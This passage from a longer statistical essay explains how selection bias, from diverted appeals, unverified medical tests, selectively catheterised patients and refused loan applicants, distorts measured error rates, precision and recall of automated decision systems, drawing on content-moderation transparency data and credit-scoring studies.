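Baseball's reversal rate is also a poor guide to the umpires' error rate. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53.6% of 8,447 challenges up to late August succeeded. Umpires were wrong on only about 20% of pitches close to the edge of the strike zone, where calls are hardest.

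### Why precision suffers more than recall

In baseball, a wrongly called strike hurts the batter and a wrongly called ball hurts the pitcher and catcher, so every wrong call hurts a player who may challenge it. Most AI decisions have no opposing party, so mistakes in a person's favour usually go uncontested.

Including the posts that the platform left up shows the effect. Suppose the platform handled a million posts, of which 120,000 broke the rules. It removed 100,000 posts, including 90,000 violations, and missed the other 30,000 violations. Authors contest removals at the base rates of 50% and 5%, and nobody contests a post that stays up.

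| Measure | All cases | After diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90.0% | 94.5% |
| Recall | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Textbook false positive rate | 1.14% | 0.57% |
| Wrong removals per 100 missed violations | 33 | 17 |

Recall falls slightly because 4,500 correct removals leave the data while all 30,000 missed violations remain. Precision rises by 4.5 percentage points, and the textbook false positive rate halves.

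This bias matters when engineers choose the score above which the platform removes a post. They have to weigh wrong removals against missed violations, but the data left after contested cases are diverted contain only half as many wrong removals per missed violation as the full data. The engineers are therefore likely to set the threshold too low and remove too many posts. Complaints from people who reported a post would offset this only slightly, by also taking some missed violations out of the data.

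Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated how different kinds of selection affect performance measures. Their model had a precision, recall and accuracy of 75% over the whole simulated population. When positive cases were twice as likely as negative cases to stay in the data, measured precision rose to 86%. Recall did not change, because it counts only positive cases. The textbook false positive rate did not change either, because selection depended on the correct answer and not on the model's prediction. Contesting depends on both, since an author can appeal only after a removal, which is why the platform's false positive rate halves.

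Corbin and colleagues also let selection depend on how difficult a case was. Precision, recall and accuracy all appeared to be 85% when mostly easy cases stayed in the data, and 63% when mostly hard cases did. An organisation whose contested cases are largely borderline would be left with mostly easy ones, so all three figures would look better than they should.

Corbin and colleagues also found a bias in the other direction, in a simulation built on real hospital records. Three models predicted the results of laboratory tests so that doctors could skip tests with predictable results. Once doctors skipped them, the models' easiest cases no longer had results to score. Performance was measured by the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUROC measured on the remaining tests was up to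 20% too low, which might lead a hospital to scrap a model that worked.

### What remains if the contested verdicts are lost

Suppose the platform knows that authors contested 9,500 removals but has lost the verdicts. The economist Charles Manski developed a way to find what such data can still establish without further assumptions, which is to consider every possible value the missing outcomes could take. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski 2003) sets out this method for missing outcomes in general.

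The monitoring team knows about 5,000 mistakes among the uncontested removals. If every contested removal was right, the total is 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions. If every one was wrong, it is 14,500. The true error rate therefore lies between 5.0% and 14.5%. In general, with r for the residual error rate and c for the contested share of decisions,

r(1 − c) ≤ e ≤ r(1 − c) + c

The interval is always c wide, which here is 9.5 percentage points. Checking more uncontested cases reduces sampling error but does not narrow the interval.

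The monitoring team's 5.5% is inside the interval, close to the bottom. To report it as the overall error rate, the team must assume that contested removals were wrong as often as uncontested ones. That would mean about 525 of the 9,500 contested removals were mistakes, but the actual number was 5,000.

The bounds for the Swahili posts are 9.0% and 14.5%. This range overlaps with the range for English posts, so the data cannot establish which group the model treats worse, or whether it treats them differently at all. It was therefore incorrect to draw either of the confident comparisons above.

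Stronger assumptions would narrow the bounds but make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) applied bounds of this kind to the early pandemic, when the people who got tested were far from a random sample of the population. It recommended collecting better data, particularly through random testing, over making stronger assumptions.

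Even the widest bounds require a count of the contested cases. If the organisation deletes that too, c is unknown.

### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers have studied a related gap in their data since at least the 1970s. To measure how well a screening test works, they need to know which patients have the disease, which may take a biopsy or another invasive procedure. Doctors mostly order that procedure for patients who test positive. The resulting distortion in the test's measured accuracy is called *verification bias*.

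*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. The test correctly flags 80 of the ill patients, so its sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is 80%. It clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients, so its specificity is 90%. Doctors verify all 170 patients who tested positive but only 83 of the 830 who tested negative. The verified patients include all 80 ill patients the test caught but only 2 of the 20 it missed, so sensitivity appears to be 98%. Specificity appears to be 47% because most of the healthy patients the test cleared are not verified.

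Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. In this example it takes three steps:

1. Find the share of verified patients with a negative test who are ill, here 2 of 83.
2. Apply that share to all 830 patients with a negative test, which gives 20 ill patients.
3. Recalculate sensitivity as 80 out of 80 + 20, or 80%. The same procedure restores specificity to 90%.

Correcting for unverified cases can change accuracy estimates drastically. Alonzo applies the correction to a study of stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test for heart disease, in 487 emergency patients with chest pain. Only 78 had the definitive examination. After correction, sensitivity fell from 74% to 24% and specificity rose from 65% to 94%. The uncorrected figures could not both have been right, whichever of the unverified patients had heart disease.

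Researchers often failed to notice the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites Greenes and Begg's review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. A later review of 112 studies in major journals found the bias in 54%.

The corrected figures can also be unstable. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical screening study of 500 patients in which doctors biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if 2 of those 40 turn out to be ill and 87% if only 1 is. One patient changes the result by ten percentage points because each biopsied patient with a normal scan represents ten patients.

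The platform would have similar trouble measuring recall. Of the 900,000 posts it left up, one in thirty broke the rules. An audit of 300 of those posts would find 10 violations on average, each representing 3,000 missed posts. But the audit could easily find 7 or 13 by chance, and the estimate of recall would be 81% or 70% when the true figure is 75%.

### Why the correction fails for contested cases

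Begg and Greenes assumed that, among patients with the same test result, doctors verify the ill and the healthy equally often. Statisticians call such data *missing at random*, even though selection may depend heavily on the test result. Under this assumption, precision needs no correction. In Alonzo's example, it is 47% both before and after patients drop out, because precision concerns only patients who tested positive, and doctors verified all of them.

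Contesting violates the assumption that verification depends only on the score. Two users may have posts with the same score of 0.93, but one of them knows that her post was a joke among friends. She is more likely to appeal, and the platform is more likely to have been wrong about her post. When such outside information affects which cases get verified, the precision estimate can be biased. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes the same problem for medical tests.

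The Begg and Greenes correction does not change the estimate in the base example. All 100,000 posts have the same result, removal, so the correction assigns the error rate among the 90,500 uncontested removals to the 9,500 contested ones and returns 5.5%.

Using the model's scores helps very little. Suppose half of the removals scored close to the threshold and had an error rate of 16%, while the other half scored high and had an error rate of 4%. The overall rate is still 10%. Authors in both halves contest 50% of wrong removals and 5% of right ones.

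| Score | Removals | True error rate | Error rate among uncontested removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the threshold | 50,000 | 16% | 9.1% |
| High | 50,000 | 4% | 2.1% |
| Average of the two halves | 100,000 | 10% | 5.6% |

Correcting for the score changes the estimated error rate from 5.5% to 5.6%. The correction would have worked if authors had contested borderline removals more often but had been unable to tell wrong removals from right ones. Here, authors contested wrong removals more often than right ones within each half, and correcting for the score cannot account for that.

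Alonzo describes a correction that Zhou proposed in 1993. It requires knowing how likely an ill patient is to be verified relative to a healthy patient with the same test result. For the platform, the equivalent ratio is the chance that a mistaken removal goes uncontested divided by the chance that a correct one does, (1 − a<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − a<sub>0</sub>), or 0.53. Dividing the odds of a mistake among the uncontested removals by 0.53 gives the true odds of 1 to 9. But an analyst cannot calculate this ratio from the uncontested cases alone, and Alonzo notes that researchers usually do not know it in practice.

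### Heart attack prediction from ECGs

Selection can make a model rank people in the wrong order, as well as making it look too good or too bad, as in the earlier cases. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied models that read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome. This is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, and it includes heart attacks. Doctors can confirm it only by catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries.

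The researchers used emergency department records from an American hospital. The patient had a catheterisation within ten days in 2,437 visits, and had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test in another 65,854. They trained three existing ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. They then applied the models to the untested patients and checked who had a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack, or died within 30 days.

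Among catheterised patients, the three models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, the AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing, because the models tended to score patients who came to harm as safer than those who did not.

In the explanation Schubert and colleagues propose, doctors catheterise a patient with a normal-looking ECG because something else alarmed them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among catheterised patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore be a sign of disease, and a model trained on them learns that association. The association does not hold for untested patients, whose doctors saw nothing alarming. The equations behind this argument have the same form as the odds above. Within a group of similar ECGs, selection multiplies the odds of hidden disease by one ratio among tested patients and by its counterpart among untested patients.

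To check the explanation, the researchers trained more models on data from a hospital in Chongqing, where all 18,909 patients had undergone the invasive examination. They trained each model to detect a different form of the disease, then tried it on the same untested American patients.

| What the model learned to detect | AUROC among untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack from a fully blocked artery | 0.709 |
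| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.310 |

A blocked artery often shows on an ECG, but unstable angina, in which blood flow is poor and blood tests show no damage to the heart muscle, may not. For the model trained on unstable angina, 34.3% of patients in the lowest-scoring tenth had a cardiac event or died, compared with 5.7% in the highest-scoring tenth.

A simulation showed the same pattern. With strongly selective testing, and 70% of the disease invisible to the model, the AUROC among untested cases was 0.378. Weighting the training data to correct for selection did not change it when the weights used only the information available to the model. Weights that also took account of the doctors' extra information raised it to 0.638. Correcting the platform's error rate by score fails in the same way as the first set of weights.

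The hospital results are harder to interpret than the simulation. A cardiac event within 30 days is only a rough sign of a missed diagnosis, and for the first three models the comparison changes both the patients and the outcome. The angina model's AUROC for cardiac events was 0.402 even among catheterised patients, which is worse than chance. At least part of its poor result among the untested must therefore come from the difference between having unstable angina and being about to have a heart attack. The blocked-artery model was better than chance in both groups, at 0.633 and 0.709.

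The same reversal could happen with contested AI decisions, because information the model lacks, such as a refused applicant's payslips or what an author knows about a joke, affects both who contests and who was wronged. A complete reversal across all the platform's decisions is much less likely, since the platform keeps more than 90% of its removals in its data, while the hospital had definitive results for only about 4% of these visits. The risk is greater among the 9,500 contested removals, where a high score may not mean what it does in the data the platform kept.

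## What do appeal records show about errors in content moderation?

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems by February 2026. The platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them (30%). These decisions include suspended accounts and hidden posts as well as removals.

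Relating the 30% reversal rate to errors requires the number of decisions platforms made over the same two years, which the Commission's announcement does not give. The Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database* allows a rough estimate. In August 2026, it listed 3.7 billion moderation decisions from the previous 180 days, 42% of them fully automated. heise online's *50 million times right* gave a count of over 3.6 billion around the time of the announcement. At that pace, platforms would make about 15 billion decisions in two years. Users would have appealed about 1.1% of them, and platforms would have reversed about 0.3%.

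But much of that total has little to do with speech. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a website that groups the database by platform. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) counted 439 million decisions by eight large social media platforms in the four months from September 2023. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million by the same eight in the second half of 2025. At those rates, the eight platforms would make about 2.5 billion decisions in two years. If all the appeals had concerned these platforms, users would have contested about 6.5% of the decisions, and platforms would have reversed about 2%.

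On either estimate, users left more than nine in ten decisions uncontested, and the 30% figure does not cover them. As with the nH Predict lawsuit, the appeals alone are compatible with almost any error rate above the share of all decisions that were reversed.

Outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These disputes are an even more selective sample. Platforms refused about 115 million appeals in two years, so fewer than one refusal in 10,000 can have reached an outside body in those six months.

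Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, ruled against the platform in over three-quarters of 1,500 disputes, but some of these rulings were defaults, made because the platform had not supplied the content (Tech Policy Press, 2025). Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists disputes about posts that platforms left up as well as posts they removed, so a ruling against a platform can mean that it removed too little.

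### Instagram's removals in early 2025

Figures for a single platform are easier to interpret. Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) covers the EU from January to June 2025. The percentages below are calculated from its counts of removed, contested and restored posts.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Share contested | Reversal rate | Share of all removals restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
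| Spam | 6,829,293 | 4.2% | 22.4% | 0.9% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 1,702,347 | 21.4% | 59.2% | 12.7% |
| Hateful conduct | 1,443,511 | 15.1% | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| Intellectual property | 542,064 | 8.2% | 77.9% | 6.4% |
| All reasons | 14,311,501 | 10.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Intellectual property has the highest reversal rate among contested removals. But Instagram restored twice as large a share of all the posts it removed for nudity as of those it removed for intellectual property, because users contested nudity removals much more often. Spam accounts for 48% of removals but only 19% of complaints, perhaps because spammers expect to lose or don't bother to complain.

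Users contested account terminations more often than post removals, probably because an account is worth more to most people than a post. Instagram terminated 43.7 million accounts. Users contested 27% of the terminations, and Instagram restored 10.5% of all terminated accounts. The reversal rate for contested terminations was 39%, almost the same as for posts.

### Why reversals set a minimum

The last column of the table is more informative about errors than the reversal rate. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that the number of reversals is a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals, regardless of who appeals. All three work at Meta, but their paper is theoretical and contains no company data.

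If a platform reverses a removal only when it was wrong on the original evidence and by the original standard, then any fixed set of removals contains at least as many wrongful removals as reversals on appeal. Each reversed removal is wrongful and is counted only once, and there may be other wrongful removals that nobody contested.

The number of successful appeals gives a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, regardless of who appealed or why. If few authors appeal, that minimum falls further below the true number. In the invented example, authors won back 5,000 of the 100,000 removed English posts, so the error rate is at least 5%. They won back only 1,000 of the 100,000 removed Swahili posts, which gives a minimum of 1%, although the true rate is 10% in both languages. The method is valid for both groups, but it gives much less protection to the group that appeals less.

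Agarwal and colleagues use the minimum to check whether a platform has met a target. In their example, a platform sets an "error budget" in advance, allowing at most 3% of its removals to be wrong. It removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals, or 4.7%. The platform can therefore tell that it has missed its target without auditing a sample.

Some of those 47,000 reversals may themselves be mistakes. The budget allowed 30,000 wrongful removals, so the platform could have met its target only if at least 17,000 of the reversals, or 36.2%, were mistaken. In general, with D for the number of removals, R for the number of reversals, b for the error budget and ε for the largest plausible share of mistaken reversals, the platform has missed its target if

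(1 − ε) × R / D > b

The platform can tell that it has exceeded its budget of 30,000 before the last appeal arrives, because the count of reversals can only rise. In the illustration, the count passes 30,000 when about 64% of the eventual reversals have arrived. If the platform were heading for 150,000 reversals, the count would pass the budget after 20% of them. Checking the count every day does not create false alarms the way repeating a statistical test would.

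A short fault can still go unnoticed when reversals are counted over a long period. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief part of the last quarter of 2025. Reversals from those days might have exceeded a daily budget without exceeding a quarterly one.

A reversal count below the budget is not evidence that the moderation is good, and sometimes the count could not have exceeded the budget. If authors can appeal only 2% of removals, reversals will stay below a 3% budget even if every removal was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to report such a result as uninformative. They also warn that a platform can avoid a finding by granting fewer appeals, which leaves every wrongful removal in place.

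### What breaks the minimum

The proof fails if reversals include removals that were not wrong when they were made. A correct removal can be reversed because the user supplies new evidence, as with the refused applicant's payslips. Users who later showed they had a licence may explain part of the 78% reversal rate for intellectual property on Instagram.

A more lenient standard on appeal has the same effect. Suppose a platform's auditors count a borderline post as a violation, but its appeal reviewers restore posts whenever they are in doubt. By the auditors' standard, some of the restored posts were correctly removed. The count must also exclude posts restored out of goodwill or because the rules changed.

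According to Agarwal and colleagues, the most likely problem is that reversals and removals come from different populations. A log of restored posts may include bulk restorations after engineers withdrew a faulty model, or appeals against removals from an earlier period. Instagram's figures have the second problem, since Meta notes that complaints and restorations can concern posts removed before the reporting period. The 3.9% in the table is therefore only an approximate minimum for the first half of 2025.

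Even the number of decisions can be uncertain. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared Instagram's transparency reports with the Commission's database. One report listed 18.0 million account terminations, while the database contained 12.6 million for the same period. For the next period, the report listed 18.5 million and the database contained 23.7 million. In the first period, dividing the number of restored accounts by the database's count instead of the report's would raise the supposed minimum error rate by 43%.

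Wrongly refused appeals do not invalidate the proof. They make the count of reversals too low, so the minimum still holds but is less informative. Outside bodies overturned 52% of closed cases, which suggests that such refusals occur but does not show how common they are. If the model, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a rule in the same way, authors will lose appeals they should have won, and the auditors will miss these errors.

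### A maximum for recall

Reports from users set a similar limit for missed violations. When a platform leaves a post up and then removes it after confirming a user's report, it has conceded a false negative. The number of confirmed reports is therefore a minimum for missed violations, which gives a maximum for recall:

recall ≤ correct removals / (correct removals + confirmed reports)

Agarwal and colleagues give an example with a million removals and 140,000 confirmed reports of violations the platform missed. Even if every removal was correct, recall, the share of violations caught, was at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. Subtracting the 47,000 reversed removals lowers the maximum to 87.2%. Any unreported violations would lower recall further, so a platform that had promised to catch 95% of violations would have missed its target.

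This works only if the correct removals include those by every system that handles the same kind of content. If a separate filter had correctly removed another two million posts, the maximum would be 95.5%, and the platform might have met its target. As with appeals, a report based on new evidence or a changed rule doesn't show that the original decision was wrong.

The upper limit on recall can also be too loose to be useful. In the first half of 2025, users complained about 514,515 posts that they had reported and Instagram had left up, and Instagram then removed 39,738 of them. Set against 14.3 million removals, those 39,738 posts give a maximum recall of 99.7%. Trujillo and colleagues report that Instagram put its own recall at 73% for the following half-year. Counting every confirmed report, not only these complaints, would lower the maximum, but lowering it to 73% would take about 5.3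 million confirmed reports.

### Comparing reversals with an audit

A platform without a declared target might instead compare its reversals with a random audit. Suppose auditors re-review a sample and conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that at most 35,000 of the million removals were wrong, but the platform has reversed 47,000. This seems to suggest that moderation has become worse than the audit indicated, and that the platform could use the comparison to detect poor quality.

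Agarwal and colleagues prove that this alarm cannot work as intended. Reversals cannot outnumber wrongful removals, so if reversals exceed the audit's upper limit, wrongful removals do too, and the limit was too low. A sound audit's limit is too low at most 2.5% of the time, so the alarm has at most a 2.5% chance of going off, whether the model gets 1% of its removals wrong or 20%.

For example, suppose wrongful removals rise from 30,000 to 100,000. A sound audit detects the additional mistakes, so its upper limit rises to perhaps 110,000. Reversals also rise, to 50,000, but don't trigger the alarm because they are still well below the new limit. They would have exceeded a fixed budget of 30,000, which would have revealed the decline.

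When the audit and the appeal records do conflict, the cause is usually a measurement problem. They may cover different removals, or their reviewers may apply different standards. Diversion can also cause a conflict, because the comparison assumes that the audit's sample does not depend on who appealed, and an audit of only uncontested removals violates that assumption.

The comparison still does not reliably detect diversion. In the base example, an audit of 1,000 uncontested removals puts the error rate at 5.5%, with an upper limit of 6.9%. Reversals amount to 5% of all removals, so the comparison raises no alarm, although the audit has missed half of the mistakes. If authors contested 90% of wrongful removals, the audit would find an error rate of only 1.2% and reversals would reach 9%, which would expose the problem. With the other numbers unchanged, reversals exceed the audit's central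 estimate only when authors contest more than about 53% of wrongful removals.

Adding the two counts is better than comparing them, because adding gave the right answer for both the English and the Swahili posts. Financial auditors similarly combine errors projected from a sample with errors they already know about, and do so routinely.

### Accuracy figures built from complaints

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report its accuracy indicators separately for each official EU language. Under a standard template, platforms must state accuracy, precision and recall for content they removed automatically and explain how they calculated these figures. The first reports in this format appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

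The rules do not say how a platform should determine whether a removal was wrong, so it can have experts re-review a random sample, or it can count every removal that nobody successfully contested as correct. The rules also do not require platforms to set a target in advance, and without one they cannot check their errors against an error budget.

Meta has used an "automation overturn rate" to estimate errors in its automated moderation. This is the share of content acted on by automated systems that Meta later restored. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. Meta calls it an approximate indicator and acknowledges that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

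An indicator of this kind improves when a platform grants fewer appeals. In the base example, the platform reverses 5,000 of 100,000 removals, so it could report an accuracy of 95%. If it told reviewers to refuse half of the appeals they now grant, it would reverse 2,500 and report 97.5%. Abolishing appeals would raise the figure to 100%. Both changes would leave more authors with a wrongful removal, while precision would stay at 90%. The appeal record can't be used to check the figure, because both come from the same count.

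Comparisons between languages are equally difficult. Instagram's overturn rate was 22.1% for Danish posts and 6.1% for Spanish ones. If the restored posts were removed by mistake, each rate is the minimum share of automatic removals that were wrong in that language, so the gap may only reflect who appealed.

Platforms also use different measures. Sekwenz and colleagues found an overturn rate of 8.4% in Instagram's reports, while TikTok reported a "specific accuracy" of 98.6% and an error rate of 1.4%. The two companies defined mistakes differently, so these figures do not show that Instagram's systems made six times as many.

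Agarwal and colleagues summarise two proposed solutions to this problem. Schwemer (2024), in *Decision Quality and Errors in Content Moderation*, pointed out that complaints understate errors because many people don't appeal, and suggested estimating the missing share. The result depends heavily on that estimate. For example, 5,000 reversals would imply 10,000 wrongful removals if half of them were reversed, but 20,000 if only a quarter were. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, proposed estimating precision and recall from random samples rather than appeals. This costs more but avoids having to guess how many people didn't appeal.

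### Meta's published precision

Meta now also publishes precision figures estimated from samples. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures, which were more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gave figures of about 91% and 92% by the end of the first half of 2026.

Meta measures precision by having people label samples of the content it acted on, and it reports the result with a 95% confidence interval. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta says the measurement covers most but not all enforcement actions, and that labelling mistakes can affect it. Refusing more appeals would not improve the precision figure. Meta's *False Positive Volume* describes how the company combines precision with the amount of content it acted on to estimate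 the number of wrongful removals.

The sampled figures differ considerably from those in the EU reports.

| Measure | What it covers | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, third quarter of 2025 | Removals worldwide | Over 90% | Over 87% |
| Precision, second half of 2025 | Automated moderation in the EU | 96% | 97% |
| Precision, end of first half of 2026 | Enforcement worldwide | About 91% | About 92% |

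Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures in the middle row. Those figures cover a different region and type of decision from the others, so the gap does not prove that either measurement is wrong. But the 97% is hard to reconcile with Instagram's earlier appeal record. A 3% error rate on the 14.3 million removals in the first half of 2025 would mean about 429,000 wrongful removals, but Instagram restored 559,393 posts. If the 97% held for those removals, at least 23% of the restored posts would have been removed correctly. However, the 97% comes from a different half-year and excludes the 14% of removals that were not automatic.

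Facebook and Instagram reported accuracy that rounded to 100.00%, although Facebook's recall was only 52%. For user content, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall. This is probably because accuracy also counts harmless posts that a platform correctly left alone. When nearly all posts are harmless, a model can miss almost every violation and still have high accuracy.

Meta's sampled precision also makes it possible to estimate how diversion would change the error rate measured on a real platform. Suppose 13% of Instagram's removals in the first half of 2025 were wrong, the highest rate compatible with its first worldwide figure. Instagram would then have wrongly removed about 1.86 million posts and restored 30% of them. If it had diverted all contested removals and audited only the rest, it would have measured an error rate of about 10%. If the true rate was 8%, as the 2026 figure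 suggests, Instagram would have restored 49% of its wrongful removals, and the audit would have found an error rate of 4.6%.

These calculations assume that every restored post was a mistake and every refused appeal was correctly decided, and they apply worldwide error rates to European removals. Under those assumptions, diverting a tenth of Instagram's removals would hide about a fifth to two-fifths of its error rate.

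## What does credit scoring show about learning from a filtered population?

A lender learns who repays only among the applicants it accepts, but it has to use its next scorecard on everyone who applies. *Reject inference* is the practice of guessing how refused applicants would have repaid and adding those guesses to the data. Researchers have written about it since at least the late 1970s. In a few cases they could check the guesses because a lender had accepted nearly everyone for a while.

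### Why accepted applicants cannot settle the matter

The statisticians David Hand and William Henley raised the basic objection in a 1993 paper, *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* As Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, explain, it concerns applicants who look alike to the new model. Training on accepted applicants gives the right default probabilities only if, for any set of characteristics x that the model uses,

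P(default | x, accepted) = P(default | x, refused)

The lender can observe the default rate only among the applicants it accepted. Suppose 200 applicants look identical to the new model, but the old scorecard also counted court judgments for debt, and the lender refused the 100 applicants who had one. Of the 100 it accepted, 10 default. If 10 of the refused applicants would also have defaulted, the default rate for the whole group is 10%. If 50 of them would have defaulted, the rate is 30%. The lender's data are the same in both cases, so to estimate the group's rate it needs either outcomes for some refused applicants or an assumption about them.

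The equation is easier to defend when the new model includes everything the old one used. Even then, a lender that refused every unemployed applicant cannot learn from its own loans how unemployment affects repayment. Banasik and Crook (2007) give this example in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*.

### The main methods and their assumptions

The simplest method treats every refused applicant as a defaulter, which is reasonable only if the old scorecard was nearly perfect. Some lenders instead check credit bureau records to see how refused applicants repaid other lenders. This assumes applicants would have repaid the lender that refused them in the same way, and it provides little information about people whom every lender refused. Barakova, Glennon and Palvia, in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, used bureau records and found that ignoring refused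 applicants significantly affected the accuracy of forecasts.

In *extrapolation*, an analyst trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to predict which refused applicants would have defaulted, and trains a second model on both groups. This assumes that the pattern among accepted applicants continues among the refused. If it does, the added labels contain almost no new information, because they came from the first model. In a variant called *parcelling*, the analyst groups refused applicants by score and randomly labels a share of each group as defaulters. The analyst can set that share above the default rate of accepted applicants with similar scores, so the result depends on the analyst's guess.

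*Reweighting*, also called augmentation, weights accepted applicants so that they also represent refused ones. If a score band contains 20 accepted and 80 refused applicants, each accepted applicant counts five times. In general, the weight is (A + R)/A, where A and R are the numbers accepted and refused in the band. The method assumes that both groups in a band default at the same rate, which Hand and Henley questioned.

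The economist James Heckman took a different approach in the 1970s, by modelling the selection as well as the outcome. For lending, the two equations are

tendency to default = f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + ε<sub>1</sub>

tendency to be accepted = f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + ε<sub>2</sub>

The ε terms stand for influences missing from the data. If a loan officer notices something reassuring that the form does not record, the applicant is more likely to be accepted than x<sub>2</sub> suggests and less likely to default than x<sub>1</sub> suggests, so the two errors are negatively correlated. The method estimates that correlation and corrects the default model for it. It assumes that the errors are normally distributed, and in practice it relies on a variable that affects acceptance but does not belong in the default equation. The *bivariate probit* is a version for yes-or-no outcomes.

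*Self-learning* repeats extrapolation in small steps. A model labels only the refused applicants for whom its predictions are most confident, is retrained on the enlarged data, and then labels more. The method assumes that a given level of confidence is as reliable for refused applicants as for accepted ones. When that is false, wrong labels from each round become training data for the next.

### A lender that accepted almost everyone

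In 1997, a British lender accepted virtually all applicants for one product and recorded which ones it would normally have refused. The data cover 12,208 people, and the lender transferred about 35% of their accounts to debt recovery within 12 months.

The provider would normally have accepted about two-thirds of the applicants. Crook and Banasik trained one model on that group and another on everyone, then tested both on a fresh sample of all applicants. The AUROCs were 0.782 and 0.784, so training on the filtered data did almost no harm. Testing on filtered data did more harm because it overstated the first model's performance. On accepted applicants alone, that model's AUROC was 0.793, and it appeared to classify 76% of people correctly when the true figure was 71%.

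The researchers built an acceptance rule from the 2,540 Scottish applicants and used it to rank the other 9,668. To simulate a stricter lender, they then treated only the top 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% as accepted.

| Share accepted | AUROC measured on accepted applicants | True AUROC | Overestimate | Loss from training on accepted applicants only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.865 | 0.782 | 0.083 | 0.023 |
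| 40% | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| 60% | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| 80% | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

At every level, the filter distorted the measurement about three to seven times as much as it damaged the model. *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003) had already found that the overestimate could be very large and grew as the accepted group became safer.

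The strictest lender made worse decisions mostly because it didn't know the default rate among all applicants. Its model classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for the model trained on everyone. The lender had chosen its cut-off to suit a group in which 11% defaulted, while 33% of all applicants did. Moving the cut-off to match the true default rate, without changing the model, raised its accuracy to 72.6% and closed about two-thirds of the gap.

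None of the methods tested on these data supplied that number. Extrapolation changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and Crook and Banasik called it "both useless and harmless". For the strictest lender, the bivariate probit raised the AUROC from 0.7842 to 0.7844. Reweighting made the ranking worse, lowering the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.737.

Counts in Banasik and Crook's 2007 paper show why reweighting failed. The model that calculated the weights classed 167 of the strictest lender's 1,289 accepted applicants as similar to refused ones. These 167 had to represent 5,157 refused applicants. Only 10% of the 167 defaulted, about the same rate as other accepted applicants, but 39% of the refused applicants did. The acceptance rule had used a more detailed version of the data than the weighting model, and had picked out applicants who were safer than they looked to that model. Applying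 the weights to these counts gives a default rate of about 15% for all applicants, when the true rate was 33%.

These results come from one product in one year. In *Variable reduction, sample selection bias and bank retail credit scoring*, Marshall, Tang and Milne (2014) studied a large UK bank and did find a significant correlation between loan approval and repayment. Modelling approval and repayment together improved their forecasts by an economically significant amount.

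### Monedo's random approvals

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed recent test, using 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain from the online lender Monedo. Monedo had accepted 39,579, refused 18,047 and approved the other 1,967 at random, including some it would normally have refused. In the random group, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the accepted group.

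The researchers changed ordinary self-learning to limit the spread of mistakes:

1. A filter removes the refused applicants who are least like the accepted ones, because predictions about them are unreliable. It also removes those who are most alike, because they add little.
2. A simple logistic regression scores a random part of the remainder. Only the most extreme scores receive labels, and more of these labels are "bad" than "good", since refused applicants default more often.
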